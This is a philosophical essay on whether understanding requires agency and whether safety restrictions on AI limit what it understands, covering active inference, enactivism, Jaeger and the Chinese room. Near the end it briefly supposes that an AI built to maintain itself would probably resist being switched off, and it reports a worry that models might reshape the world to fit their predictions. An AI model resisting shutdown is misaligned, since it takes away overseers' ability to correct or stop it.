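# Does understanding require agency? Acting, knowing, and the case for restricting AI systems

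## What the question is, and the terms it turns on

Whether understanding requires agency is a question in the theory of knowledge, the philosophy of mind and, lately, AI safety. To understand something is to grasp how it works well enough to explain it, predict it and say what would happen if some part of it changed, though accounts differ on which of these is essential. Agency is the capacity to choose actions in pursuit of goals, and it comes in degrees. Some philosophers and scientists hold that a system understands the world only if it can act on it and see what its actions change. Others think a well-informed observer who doesn't act can understand as much as anyone. The disagreement matters to AI developers because one of the simplest ways to make a powerful system safer is to limit what it can do.

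One person has read everything in print about sailing but has never been in a boat, and another has sailed for thirty years and reads nothing. The reader clearly lacks a skill, and would fumble the ropes if she took the helm in a gust. But skill at sailing is different from understanding it, and she may well explain better than the sailor how a boat can make headway against the wind. Perhaps she also lacks a sense of what the boat would do if the wind shifted or she let the sail out a little. Anyone can test that by asking her. If she answers correctly, it is hard to say what she lacks apart from the skill. If she doesn't, it remains open whether she read the wrong books or whether no amount of reading could have taught her.

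Applied to AI, the thought that acting matters can harden into an argument:

1. Understanding the world requires agency.
2. Agency requires unrestricted interaction with the world.
3. Safety measures restrict an AI's interaction with the world.
4. Therefore a safely restricted AI does not fully understand the world.

The word "fully" in the conclusion doesn't match the premises, which at face value imply that a restricted AI has no agency and so no understanding at all. The milder conclusion follows only if the premises are read as matters of degree, so that more freedom means more agency and more agency means more understanding. A small restriction may then reduce understanding only slightly, which is much less alarming. Premise 3 is true of some safety measures and false of others, since engineers can inspect a model's internal states without narrowing what it can do. Most of the dispute,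 though, is over "requires" in premise 1 and "unrestricted" in premise 2.

### Four meanings of "requires"

On the constitutive reading, agency is part of what understanding is, much as having three sides is part of being a triangle. Someone who has only read about sailing therefore cannot understand it, whatever she can say about it and however good her books are. Active inference lends itself to this reading. It is a theory on which organisms perceive, learn and act to keep their sensations close to what their internal model of the world predicts.

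On the developmental reading, agency is necessary for acquiring understanding, but what understanding consists in is left open. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) draws a parallel distinction about feeling. Perhaps nobody can build a mental model of love without having been in love, but the understanding consists in the model, which the experience only causes. A developmental claim about sailing would be that only time in boats produces the right model. Part of the issue is whether one person can pass understanding to another by telling, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) records disagreement about this. Myles Burnyeat denied that understanding can be passed on in the way knowledge can, since a teacher can explain diabetes well and the class may still not understand it. In Stephen Grimm's counterexample, you ask why I am late, I say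 "traffic", and you then understand why.

On the evidential reading, a system has to act to *show* that it understands. An examiner might refuse to certify our reader until she has taken a boat round the harbour. That may be a sensible policy, but it concerns what the examiner can find out, and the reader may have understood all along. Successful action is also not very good evidence by itself. *A theory of understanding for artificial intelligence* (Zhang, Aronowitz and Aspuru-Guzik, 2024) describes a driver, Bob, who is poor at explaining or identifying safe driving but has an excellent record because he obeys the prompts from his car's safety system.

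Finally, agency may help understanding without being necessary for it. Hardly anyone disputes this enhancing claim, but it is too weak to support the argument, because any help that acting gives might also come from something else. It is also easy to confuse with its converse, that understanding helps action. Edge's *Learning By Thinking* defends the view that working out why something happened is crucial to predicting and intervening later, but this doesn't establish whether understanding requires action.

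People confuse the constitutive and evidential readings more often than any others, and Chen and colleagues give an example of the problem this causes. Two programs predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP consults a table of past observations, while EQUATION computes the distance as half of *g* times the time squared. On some test LOOK-UP scores 83% and EQUATION 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. A scientist who thinks understanding consists in test performance will rank LOOK-UP higher. One who treats performance as evidence of understanding can prefer EQUATION, because the formula represents how distance depends on time and the table does not. LOOK-UP can't make a prediction for a time that is missing from its table. The two scientists disagree even though they accept all the same facts about the programs. The same disagreement arises over agency, where the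 question is whether steering a boat well constitutes understanding or is evidence of it.

If understanding requires agency, past agency may be enough. Suppose an accident leaves the sailor with thirty years' experience unable to move. It would be strange to say that her understanding of sailing ended that day. A defender of the constitutive claim can answer that she still acts in other ways, such as planning and talking, but then understanding requires only a kind of agency that a fairly tightly restricted AI might also have.

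Past and present agency are more separate in AI systems than in people. Chen and colleagues distinguish a trained system, whose parameters are frozen, from an embedded system, which can draw on tools, databases or human instructions while it runs. A model might learn by trial and error in a simulator and then run with frozen parameters and text as its only output, roughly like the paralysed sailor. Another might learn passively, from data it neither chose nor caused, and later get a web browser and a robot arm, like the reader on her first day afloat.

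Some philosophers think history matters to understanding apart from what it leaves behind in the learner. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has come to know a patient, Alex, through many conversations. It has never met another patient, Alex B., who is so similar that conversations with her would have left the system in exactly the same internal state. Anyone inclined to say that the system understands Alex but not Alex B. is treating causal history as a condition of understanding. Grimm (2009), in *Understanding*, gives a reason to resist this view. We judge whether Paul knows how to fix a computer by whether he can do it, and we don't change our judgment when we learn that he picked up the ability by luck. If understanding is like know-how in this respect, a system with the right abilities understands, whether or not it acted to get them. Even a strict requirement of contact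 with the world would not require the system to act. Chen and colleagues report the view that language models can refer to strawberries because some of the people who wrote their training text had interacted with strawberries. Critics reply that proper grounding, the connection between a symbol and the thing it is about, requires senses and a body, or an intention to communicate.

### What understanding is

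Whether agency belongs in premise 1 depends on what one takes understanding to be. Kelp (2017), in *Understanding Phenomena*, sorts the literature into explanationists, who think the key to understanding is knowing explanations, and manipulationists, who think it is an ability to manipulate certain representations.

In simple cases, the explanationist says that you understand why your house burned down if you grasp that faulty wiring was the cause. This account depends on what "grasp" means. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, agrees that possessing a correct explanation is not enough and proposes that someone grasps a property to the extent that she can recognise instances of it. A person who can recite "faulty wiring" but could not tell faulty wiring from sound wiring has a poor grasp of her own explanation. Recognising faulty wiring may require perception, or at least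 the ability to classify, but it does not obviously require doing anything to the wiring.

Grimm uses a spilled cup of coffee to show the difference between having an explanation and understanding. A woman in a café knocks her table with her knee and the coffee spills. If a reliable witness tells me that the knock caused the spill, I know the cause, but I might still be unable to say whether a harder knock would have spilled it too, or whether the cup would have stayed upright without any knock. For the philosopher James Woodward, understanding centres on the ability to answer such questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

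The questions in Woodward's account are often about interventions, that is, about setting some variable from outside as an experimenter does. Answering such a question does not involve performing the intervention, even though the subject matter makes the account look favourable to agency. Researchers who test for this kind of understanding mostly use verbal tests, which a candidate could pass without touching anything. *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025) proposes testing whether someone understands a technical artefact by asking what-if questions about changes in its circumstances and its design. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) puts 220 open-ended what-if questions to language models, 113 of them about science and technology.

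The manipulationists tie understanding even more closely to action. Car mechanics who understand engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and anticipate how a change in one part will affect the others. Alison Hills, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, describes understanding as a kind of cognitive control. To understand that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy, one has to be able to work with the relation between the two claims and draw further inferences from it. Accepting the reason on someone's word isn't enough. For Grimm, grasping a system mentally is something like grasping a lever by moving it and watching what else moves. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) reports that Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks call a theory intelligible to scientists who can recognise its characteristic qualitative consequences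 without exact calculation. Someone who sees at once that a sealed gas will press harder on its container when heated meets that standard for that piece of physics.

All of these are abilities, and the manipulating they involve happens in thought. Hills's account doesn't require anyone to give money to charity, and the mechanic can diagnose the engine over the telephone. If drawing an inference counts as something a thinker does, these accounts do involve a thin, inward sort of agency, but locking a network port doesn't take that away. Some doubters, such as Kareem Khalifa, accept that understanding involves abilities but deny that these go beyond what ordinary scientific testing and knowledge already require.

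A smaller group of accounts makes action part of understanding. Smith (2014), in *Explanation, understanding, and control*, holds that to understand why something is so, one must possess a representation of a successful explanation and be able to use it to form rational intentions across a range of conceivable conditions. A system with no intentions fails that test by definition, but the paralysed sailor passes, because forming an intention does not require carrying it out. Zhang and colleagues go further and tie understanding to behaviour of every kind. To understand a friend is, in part, to be able to cheer him up. Language models answer questions about apples well enough, but they cannot drink a cup of apple juice and tell what it is made from, and Zhang and colleagues count that as a limit on what the models understand about apples. One might object that this shows only that the models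 cannot drink or taste. The framework allows for this objection, because it leaves a "verifier", whoever is judging, to decide which inputs bear on the subject. A verifier who cares about recipes and orchards will leave out the juice test, so the need for action comes from the verifier's choice of test.

Recent philosophical work on AI mostly leaves agency out of its core definitions of understanding. Chen and colleagues divide accounts into model-based ones, where understanding lies in a system's internal representations, and ability-based ones, where it lies in performance. They treat causal history and conscious experience as optional further conditions, and embodiment mainly as one way to supply the causal history, alongside tool use and human labelling of images.

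Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, sets four conditions for understanding. The system must contain an adequate internal model of some aspect of its target, and the model must track the property in question without memorising it. Stable "bridge principles", such as the routines that turn the world into data and outputs into predictions, must connect the model to the target. The system must also be able to use the model to derive the property, at least approximately. None of these conditions mentions acting on the target. Freeborn does call the system an "agent", but he also applies the word to organisations and idealised statistical reasoners, so it doesn't imply agency in the sense used here. He uses planetary motion as an example. Tycho Brahe had accurate tables, Kepler had ellipses, Newton derived the ellipses from a force law, and Gauss found something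 deeper still. Each understood more than the one before, though none of them could act on the planets.

Freeborn describes a stronger, causal sort of understanding but does not develop it. A model with causal understanding would have to get right both the probability of an outcome *p* when someone sets a variable *X* to a value, written P(*p* | do(*X* = *x*)), and the probability of *p* when *X* is observed to have that value, written P(*p* | *X* = *x*). These can differ a great deal. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but forcing the needle down does not produce one. If any kind of understanding requires agency, causal understanding is a likely candidate, because a spectator only observes the needle and the weather without intervening on either.

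### What a designer can restrict

"Restriction" covers several things that a designer can do separately. She can limit the system's actions during training, by having it learn from recorded text and video instead of experimenting in a simulator or laboratory. She can limit the actions available to it in use (its affordances), so that it can display text but not run code or move a robot arm. She can restrict its goals, by trying to build a system that does not prefer some states of the world to others, as in the Scientist AI design of Yoshua Bengio and his nonprofit LawZero. Or she can restrict its thoughts and conclusions, by training it not to follow certain lines of reasoning or reach certain answers.

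How much a restriction impairs understanding depends on which claim about understanding is true. If acting is necessary only for learning, then limiting a system's actions in use takes away nothing it has already learned, and limits on training are the ones to worry about. On Smith's account, restricting goals looks most dangerous, because it is hard to see how a system could form rational intentions if it wanted nothing. For Hills and Grimm, the most dangerous restriction is on thought. A model that cannot work out what would follow if a reactor's cooling failed lacks the ability they describe, however many tools it has. A model that works this out privately but declines to report the result still understands, although it withholds the evidence. On the manipulationist view, then, a designer could block every external action without affecting understanding, or badly damage understanding even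 with every external action still allowed.

Premise 2 fails even for someone who accepts premise 1 in its strongest, constitutive form. If understanding needs some interaction, a system's designers must leave it some actions. Premise 2 would be true only if they had to leave it every action it could conceivably take, and no human has ever had that freedom. Geologists cannot rerun an ice age, and sailors cannot choose the wind or anchor where the harbour authority forbids it. If agency required unrestricted interaction, there would be no agents, and by premise 1 nobody would understand anything.

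A more careful defender would replace "unrestricted" with "enough of the right kind". This is a serious position, since *R* can be large and still leave out the actions that matter. An AI free to run any code but barred from every laboratory might learn a great deal about software and less about chemistry. But this change turns a general argument against restriction into a question about particular restrictions and particular subjects. Someone who may pull one lever and watch what it moves can find out what that lever does. A ban on touching the lever beside it doesn't limit what she can learn about the first, unless the two are linked.

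## The view that understanding is a way of acting

Some philosophers and scientists have thought that acting on something, such as pulling a lever to find out what it does, is more than one way of learning among several and is closer to what knowing consists in. Giambattista Vico, a professor of rhetoric in Naples, argued in 1710 that the true and the made are interchangeable, so that we can know the truth about what we make. On his view, only God can know nature, because God made it, but people can understand laws and institutions because people made them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Giambattista Vico (1668—1744)* explains that Vico aimed this principle partly at Descartes. A sceptic already grants that he exists, so "I think, therefore I am" gives him nothing new. He lacks knowledge of the causes of his ideas, whereas a maker knows the cause of what he has made.

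Vico doesn't seem to have held that people can know *only* what they make, a strict reading of the principle that would make physics hopeless. Daboin, in *Vico on the Meaning and Nature of Scientific Cognition*, points out that he meant the 1710 treatise to serve experimental physics. That makes some sense, since an experimenter makes something, such as the slope down which a ball rolls.

Two centuries later the American pragmatist John Dewey attacked what he called the spectator theory of knowledge. He thought philosophers had modelled knowing on looking, in which a viewer observes a separate object without changing it. Dewey started from Darwin instead. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Dewey* describes his view, human thinking is part of the world we try to know, because it is part of how organisms adapt to their environments. Dewey held that thinking begins when an animal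 can't tell what its situation calls for, so it hesitates and looks around.

### Seeing and staying alive

Even looking may not fit the spectator model. According to many theories of vision, the brain builds a detailed internal picture of the scene, and activity in this picture produces the experience of seeing. In *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, O'Regan and Noë (2001) object that this doesn't explain how an internal picture could produce an experience at all. They propose that seeing is a way of acting, a particular way of exploring the environment. A perceiver has a practical grasp of "sensorimotor contingencies", the rules by which sensations change as one moves. In the case of touch, for example, to feel that a sponge is soft is to be aware that one can press it and that it will yield.

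This is a theory of perception, and much of what people understand, such as inflation or the last ice age, cannot be seen or felt. Also, a person doesn't have to press a sponge to be aware that it would yield, and this awareness is the what-if knowledge that Woodward's account requires.

In *The Embodied Mind* (1991), Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch set out enactivism, which makes the broader claim that cognition consists in a living system's own activity in its environment. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, relate this to machines by separating meaning from information, which is only a statistical correlation between two systems. The mercury in a thermometer correlates with the temperature, but the temperature doesn't matter to the thermometer. An AI with a large internal model has a related difficulty, because anything in the model might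 bear on its present situation and it can't search all of it each time. Organisms seem to avoid this problem. A hungry animal doesn't list the objects in a field and then work out which ones are food.

Enactivists explain the difference by how living things are organised. In a cell, each process enables some other process and depends on another. Kiverstein and colleagues call such a network autonomous, and also precarious, because it falls apart if the processes stop. Since the cell can fail to keep itself going, some exchanges with its surroundings are good for it and others bad, whatever an observer may think. Ezequiel Di Paolo adds another condition, adaptivity. An adaptive system can tell when it is drifting towards the limits of what it can survive, and it turns back before reaching them. The standard example is a bacterium that swims towards a nutrient and away from a poison. The bacterium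 changes its own relation to its environment, whereas a stone in a stream is only moved by the water.

This is a persuasive account of why sugar matters to a bacterium. But the bacterium doesn't understand sugar in the sense at issue here, since it can't explain anything about sugar or say what would happen if the molecule were different. Kiverstein and colleagues use "meaning" and "relevance" interchangeably, but something can be relevant to a creature that doesn't know how it works. So enactivism needs a further step, from things mattering to a system to the system understanding them. Perhaps a system to which nothing mattered could never tell which considerations were relevant, and so would explain and predict badly outside narrow tasks. But that is a claim about performance, which one could test on a machine.

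### Active inference

Active inference is a mathematical version of the idea that organisms act to stay within bounds. It begins with a world model, which its proponents call a generative model. *Neural representation in active inference* (Pezzulo, D'Amato and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a joint probability distribution over observations and the hidden states that cause them. The model can be used to predict what sort of image an apple on the table would produce on the retina, and also to infer from such an image that an apple is probably there.

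The system compares its predictions with its sensory input, and the difference is prediction error. It can reduce the error by revising its beliefs, which is perception, or by changing the world until the sensations fit the prediction, which is action. It gives more weight to errors from sources it treats as reliable. Overall, it minimises variational free energy, which sets an upper limit on how improbable its sensations are according to its model. In simple cases, this is prediction error weighted by reliability.

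The theory, oddly, treats preferences as predictions. An animal in the midday sun "predicts" a body temperature of about 37°C. When it senses a higher temperature, it corrects the error by finding shade. An animal that predicted sunburn and dehydration would have no error to correct, so it would stay in the sun and be harmed.

Pezzulo, D'Amato and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated finger whose only property is its angle. In one run, the finger is vertical, but the system starts out believing it is horizontal. The system has no preferred angle and cannot move the finger, and after about a hundred steps its belief matches the real angle. In another run, the system prefers the finger to be horizontal and can move it, so both the belief and the finger end up horizontal. When the system has the preference but cannot move the finger, its belief settles halfway between the real angle and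 the preferred one, because the simulation gives the two equal weight.

The simulation is only a toy, but it bears on whether a system that can't act must misunderstand its situation. In it, inability to act distorted belief only when the system also had a preference. The system that could neither act nor prefer anything got the angle right, and the one that went wrong had a preference it couldn't satisfy.

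So far the system only reacts to the present. To plan, it has to compare policies, or sequences of actions, by the results it expects from each. The measure it uses is expected free energy, *G*. Parr and Pezzulo (2021), in *Understanding, Explanation, and Active Inference*, define *G* as the sum of two penalties, one for outcomes that depart from the preferred ones and one for outcomes that are uninformative about the hidden state. Expanding the first penalty and reversing the sign gives an equivalent form in which higher is better:

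−*G*(π) = E(log *P*(*o* | *C*)) + (H(*o*) − H(*o* | *s*))

The symbols mean the following:

- π is the policy under consideration.
- *o* is an outcome the system might observe, and *s* is the hidden state of the world.
- *C* stands for the system's preferences, and *P*(*o* | *C*) is the probability they assign to an outcome, which is high for outcomes the system favours.
- E is an average over the outcomes the system expects if it follows π.
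- H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(*o*) is the system's uncertainty about what it will observe under π, and H(*o* | *s*) is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if it knew the hidden state.

The first term therefore measures how well the expected outcomes match the system's preferences. The difference in brackets is the expected information gain, which is how much the observation should reduce uncertainty about the hidden state.

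Suppose a reward is equally likely to be in the left or the right arm of a maze, and a sign points to the correct arm nine times out of ten. Before looking, the system thinks the sign equally likely to point either way, so H(*o*) is 1 bit. If it knew where the reward was, it would still be unsure whether the sign was correct, and that uncertainty is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

Looking is therefore worth about 0.53 bits. Waiting is worth nothing, because the system sees the same thing while it waits wherever the reward is. If it has no preference between the outcomes of looking and waiting, it will look. It will wait only if its preferences make the outcome of waiting more than about 1.44 times as probable as either reading of the sign, since the base-2 logarithm of 1.44 is about 0.53.

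The information in this example comes from the sign. If an experimenter held the sign in front of a system that couldn't move, that system would also gain 0.53 bits and end up 90% confident about the right arm. So the formula explains why a system that can look will choose to, but it doesn't show that a system unable to look can't learn the same thing. Choice adds control over which observations arrive. An agent can go straight to whatever would settle its doubts, while a passive learner can learn it only if its data happen to include it.

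Active inference also defines action broadly. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* counts reading as an action, because a reader moves her eyes along the line to resolve her uncertainty about what comes next. By that standard, the woman who had only read about sailing was already acting as she read. If understanding requires no more agency than this, an AI that could only choose which document to open next would have enough.

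Parr and Pezzulo apply active inference directly to understanding. Their working definition is that a machine understands why it acted if it can infer its reasons and report them when asked. Their simulated agent starts in the middle of a maze, visits a cue that shows where the reward probably is, then goes to collect it. When asked to explain its first move, it answers in effect that it did not know where the reward was, so it explored the cue. Parr and Pezzulo built the vocabulary for this answer into the model, so the achievement is modest. Still, the agent is software with no body to keep alive, and two leading proponents of active inference were willing to describe what it did as a form of understanding.

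### From organisms to everything else

The best-known argument from active inference against passive AI is in Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024), *Generating meaning*, co-written by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and the philosopher Andy Clark. They grant that brains and generative AI both work by means of generative models. But a brain's model has to control the exchanges with the world that keep the organism alive, so it must capture how the organism's own actions change its sensations. Organisms can then test their best models by intervening in the world. Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues argue that this provides a foundation "essential to the development of genuine understanding", which generative AI systems lack because they learn passively.

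The claim is about "development", so it would count against training an AI only on recorded data, but not against disconnecting a well-trained AI from the internet.

The argument depends on what kind of test an intervention provides, because passive learners also get tested. Developers train a language model by having it predict the next word of a text and comparing its prediction with the actual word, many billions of times. *Active inference goes to school* (Di Paolo, White and colleagues, 2024; Laura Desirèe Di Paolo, not Ezequiel) gives an example of a different kind of test, in which a baby learns that its own crying brings its parents. A model that has read a million descriptions of crying babies has only other people's reports of that connection. Showing how babies learn doesn't settle whether such reports can take the place of the baby's experiment.

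The biology is not much in doubt. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025), in *Shared worlds, shared minds*, find action at every timescale, from the eye movement that typically precedes a sensation to the evolution of the nervous system. Even a child who sits watching a teacher does so in a social setting and with her own goals. But every creature known to understand anything also has a metabolism and had parents. Acting is one of many features these creatures share, and the fact that they share it doesn't show that understanding requires it. Showing that would take a reason to think acting supplies something that no other source could.

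*Shared worlds, shared minds* suggests several. One is that a system that learns only from what people have written and recorded is confined to what people know and can express. This is a serious limit on discovery, but it is a strange reason to deny that the system understands, since the people who wrote the material had the same limit and understood a good deal. The limit also applies only to data that people generate, and not to data such as seismograph readings, which record earthquakes whether or not anyone has a theory of them.

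Another suggestion is that an agent that chooses its own inputs builds more compact models of the causes and effects that matter to it. This is plausible, and the maze example shows how choosing could help. But choosing could make understanding easier to reach without being necessary for it. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston themselves raise the possibility that, with large and varied enough data, "agency may be unnecessary", because the data would already contain every relevant contingency. They doubt this but do not claim to have ruled it out.

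Di Paolo and colleagues, again with Clark as a co-author, are similarly careful. They think current language models don't show the characteristics of true understanding, but they decline to say that disembodied systems could never achieve it. So *Generating meaning* had five authors, four of whom have since co-written more tentative work.

Work on active inference also gives a reason to be wary of generalising from brains. Pezzulo, D'Amato and colleagues say that the brain learns its models to interact with the world, and "not (or not just) to understand it". If so, the way brains learn reflects the needs of a short-lived animal with limited energy, and it might be a poor guide to what understanding would require in a system that never had to find food.

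### Jaeger's argument that no algorithm is an agent

A critic of AI could reply that the problem is more basic than passive training. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), the biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger argues from a comparison between organisms and computers that no purely algorithmic system has real agency, even if it is installed in a robot and left to operate on its own.

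Organisms make themselves. A cell's metabolism produces proteins and fats, conditions inside the cell allow these to fold and assemble, and the membrane they form keeps those conditions steady. The organism's basic goal is to keep this cycle going, and nobody assigned it that goal. But a program's goals come from whoever wrote it, trained it or gave it a task. Jaeger thinks this is just as true of a language model, whose task of finding patterns in text and completing phrases is only a very general one.

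He also thinks robots have the wrong kind of body. Engineers separate software from hardware so that the same machine can run many programs, and adding wheels and cameras doesn't change that separation. A cell has no such separation. Genes specify the enzymes that read and copy them, and those enzymes work only after they fold into shape, a physical process that the genes don't encode.

Finally, Jaeger says that organisms live in a "large world", where information is scarce and often misleading, and the problem itself may not be clear. He says an algorithm operates in a small world, where its data and instructions define everything in advance, so that "the algorithm's model of the world is its world".

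Much of this may be true of life without settling anything about understanding. Jaeger grants that algorithms can have purposes, model parts of the physical world and choose among tasks with some independence. That is agency in the ordinary sense. He denies that they have "natural agency", which depends on self-manufacture. But natural agency, as he defines it, requires no cognition or intention, and bacteria have it. So it can't be enough for understanding, and he needs a separate argument that understanding requires it.

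He argues that symbols have meaning only through living agents. That may be true of a tide table, which would be just ink on paper if nobody had ever made or used one. But it is still unclear why a program that works out the tides from the positions of the sun and moon, and correctly predicts how a new breakwater would change them, must fail to understand how tides work. One could say that the program's symbols get their meaning from us, but children in a physics class also get most of their symbols from other people, and they can still understand physics.

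The origin of a system's goals seems even less likely to explain its understanding. Jaeger is right that an organism's drive to survive is part of how it maintains itself, and that nothing similar is true of a chess program. But while the sailor's will to live may explain why she learned how boats behave, it doesn't seem to be what enables her to say how one will behave in a shifting wind.

Jaeger also allows that algorithms may outdo people at particular tasks, though he would call this mimicry. A system's success at a task therefore can't refute his view, and its failure gives the view little support. This makes it hard to say how his kind of agency would change what a system could explain or predict.

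Even if the argument is sound, it does not support the worry that *restricting* an AI would prevent it from understanding. If no algorithm can be a real agent, an AI with a robot body and unrestricted internet access has no more real agency than one that can only display text. On this view, the AI would lack understanding with or without the restrictions.

### Whether language models already act

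Jaeger holds a strong view of embodiment, on which a mind needs a living body that maintains itself. Weak embodiment requires only that the system's actions affect its surroundings and that the effects come back to it as input. A robot can be embodied in the weak sense, and perhaps a program in a simulated world can be too. Some enactivists have looked for a position in between. Kiverstein and colleagues discuss a proposal by Ezequiel Di Paolo to build robots whose patterns of movement and sensation sustain themselves. Such a robot would have no metabolism, but it could keep up or lose its ways of behaving, and these might give it norms of its own.

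In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) use the weak sense to argue that language models are less passive than Pezzulo and his co-authors suppose. A model's text ends up on web pages and in other software, and people carry out the plans it gives them. In active inference terms, each word it produces is a tiny action. A model has no tangible body, but it is physically situated because it interacts with parts of the physical world. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the passivity of language models is mostly a matter of degree.

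They also think active inference predicts that passive training should work fairly well. According to the theory, a system with enough capacity will develop a rich world model just by reducing prediction error. Text reflects the world people write about, so a system that learns to predict text well should also model some of that world. Kulveit and colleagues compare the training data to overhearing human conversations that switch every few minutes to another year and another set of speakers. A listener could learn a lot about people but would often be unsure whether a sword fight was history or a video game. They suggest that some of the falsehoods language models produce come from this lack of a fixed point of view.

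On this account, the models lacked a fast loop from action back to perception. In 2023 developers trained a new generation about once a year, and the effects of one model's writing mostly didn't reach the training of the next. Kulveit and colleagues expected commercial pressure to push developers to close this gap, for example by training models on their own conversations with users. The gap has since partly closed. A coding agent now runs a program, reads the error message and tries again within seconds, although its parameters usually stay fixed while it does so.

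In their thought experiment about what the loop would add, you see the world only through dozens of security cameras and have to work out which person on the screens is you. You could do it if someone told you the colour of your hair, or you could wave a hand and see who waved. Waving is quick and hard to mistake, and it seems right that a system would learn about *itself* much more easily by acting. But knowing your hair colour works too, and you need neither method to learn about the other people on the screens.

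One might object that *Predictive Minds* sets the standard for action too low. A printed tide table affects the world, since people sail by it and their complaints may lead to corrections in the next edition, but nobody thinks it acts. Enactivists can use a distinction between "mere" and adaptive active inference that Kiverstein and colleagues drew a year earlier, in work that was not about language models. Two pendulums that fall into step are an example of mere active inference. Each can be modelled as inferring the other's state, but this is only a description, and neither can do anything to change its relation to the other. In adaptive active inference, a system selects its actions by their expected free energy, as the system in the maze did when it looked at the sign.

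This groups the tide table with the pendulums, and probably also a language model that only continues the text it receives. It less clearly excludes an AI agent that opens a file to find out which part of a program is broken. Such an agent chooses an observation for what it will reveal, which is the behaviour that the information term in the formula describes. Kiverstein and colleagues themselves illustrate adaptive active inference with a computer simulation of a bacterium learning to swim towards food.

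An enactivist can still say that the AI agent has no stake in what it does. If it never finds the broken code, no part of it begins to break down. Its standards for what is relevant come from people who had something at stake. Di Paolo and colleagues similarly say that any understanding in language models would be grounded in embodied human experience.

Enactivists disagree about whether active inference can capture the idea of a stake. *A tale of two densities* presents enactivism and active inference as one approach, on the ground that an organism's generative model exists only in what the organism does. Critics discussed by Kiverstein and colleagues reply that the mathematics covers only symmetrical interactions, whereas only the agent regulates the interaction between an agent and the world. Kiverstein and colleagues think it is too early to call the approaches incompatible, but they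 concede that nobody has yet built the formal models needed to settle the matter.

If understanding depends on having a stake, giving an AI more tools won't help it understand. Its designers would have to build a system that can fail to keep itself going and that acts to prevent this. Such a system would probably resist being switched off. Kulveit and colleagues warn of another risk. Organisms reduce prediction error partly by changing the world to fit their predictions, and a language model might start to do the same, without anyone intending it, if the loop between its actions and perceptions were tight enough.

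## The view that a thinker need not act

Enactivists hold that a mind's own activity connects it to the world. One can accept that a mind needs a connection to the world but doubt that the thinker has to make it. Someone who has never left Denmark can think about kangaroos because other people have met kangaroos and written about them. Some philosophers go further and hold that a being could think and understand a good deal without senses or any way of acting.

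### A room, a dictionary and an octopus

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in slips of paper with Chinese characters on them. He finds the same shapes in the rulebook, copies out the reply it gives, and passes it back. The rules are so good that the people outside think a native speaker wrote the answers, yet Searle doesn't understand a word. Since he does just what a computer does when it runs a program, he concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

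According to the robot reply, the room doesn't understand because it has no contact with the things its symbols stand for. If the computer were inside a robot, with a camera to see a hamburger and an arm to pick it up, its symbol for "hamburger" would mean something. Searle answered that this abandons the view he was attacking, that manipulating symbols is enough for understanding. He also thought it wouldn't help. Even if some of the slips he received came from the robot's camera, and some of the slips he handed back moved its arm, he would match shapes exactly as before, with no idea that he had just made the robot pick up a hamburger.

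Many people object that Searle is only one part of the system, and that a part needn't understand what the whole understands, much as no single nerve cell understands English. But if Searle is right, agency isn't enough to turn symbol-shuffling into understanding, because the robot acts on the world, gets the results back through its camera, and still understands nothing. This leaves open whether acting is necessary for understanding. Searle thought the missing ingredient was whatever it is about brains that produces minds.

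The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad took more from the robot reply. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), he asked how anyone could learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more characters. Harnad thought that some basic symbols must get their meaning from an ability to pick out the things they name using the senses. As David Chalmers puts it in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), the symbol "RED" would have to be grounded in seeing red. Other symbols can then be defined using the basic ones. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and is told that a zebra is a striped horse, will recognise a zebra when she sees one.

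Harnad's theory requires rather little contact with the world. A speaker need never have met most of the things she talks about, and she can recognise a horse without doing anything to it. A system that had a camera and could learn to sort what it saw might therefore have grounded symbols without being able to act. By contrast, the psychologists Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy, whom Chalmers cites, think word meaning must be based on action as well as perception.

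Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the problem to language models in *Climbing Towards NLU* (2020; NLU is natural language understanding). Two castaways, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen an island, but it becomes so good at predicting B's replies that it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well, and when A describes a catapult for throwing coconuts, it gets by with compliments. Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to fight it off with some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are and has nothing useful to tell her.

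Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, and they claim that nobody can recover it from patterns of words alone. They also predict that a system trained only on such patterns will fail a sensitive enough test. But the octopus's performance must depend on what it has overheard. The castaways may never have discussed bears, whereas a language model's training text includes plenty of advice about them. If a system trained on text gives A advice that works, the prediction is wrong in that case and only the claim about meaning is left.

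Bender and Koller also accept that a learner with data besides text might learn meaning. Their octopus can already act, so seeing the things the messages describe would help it more than a further ability to act.

### Borrowed reference

The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still referred to elms, because other English speakers could tell the difference and he meant by the word what they did. He also imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, a woman on Earth and her double on Twin Earth could have had all the same thoughts and feelings about what they drank, but her word "water" referred to H₂O and her double's to XYZ.

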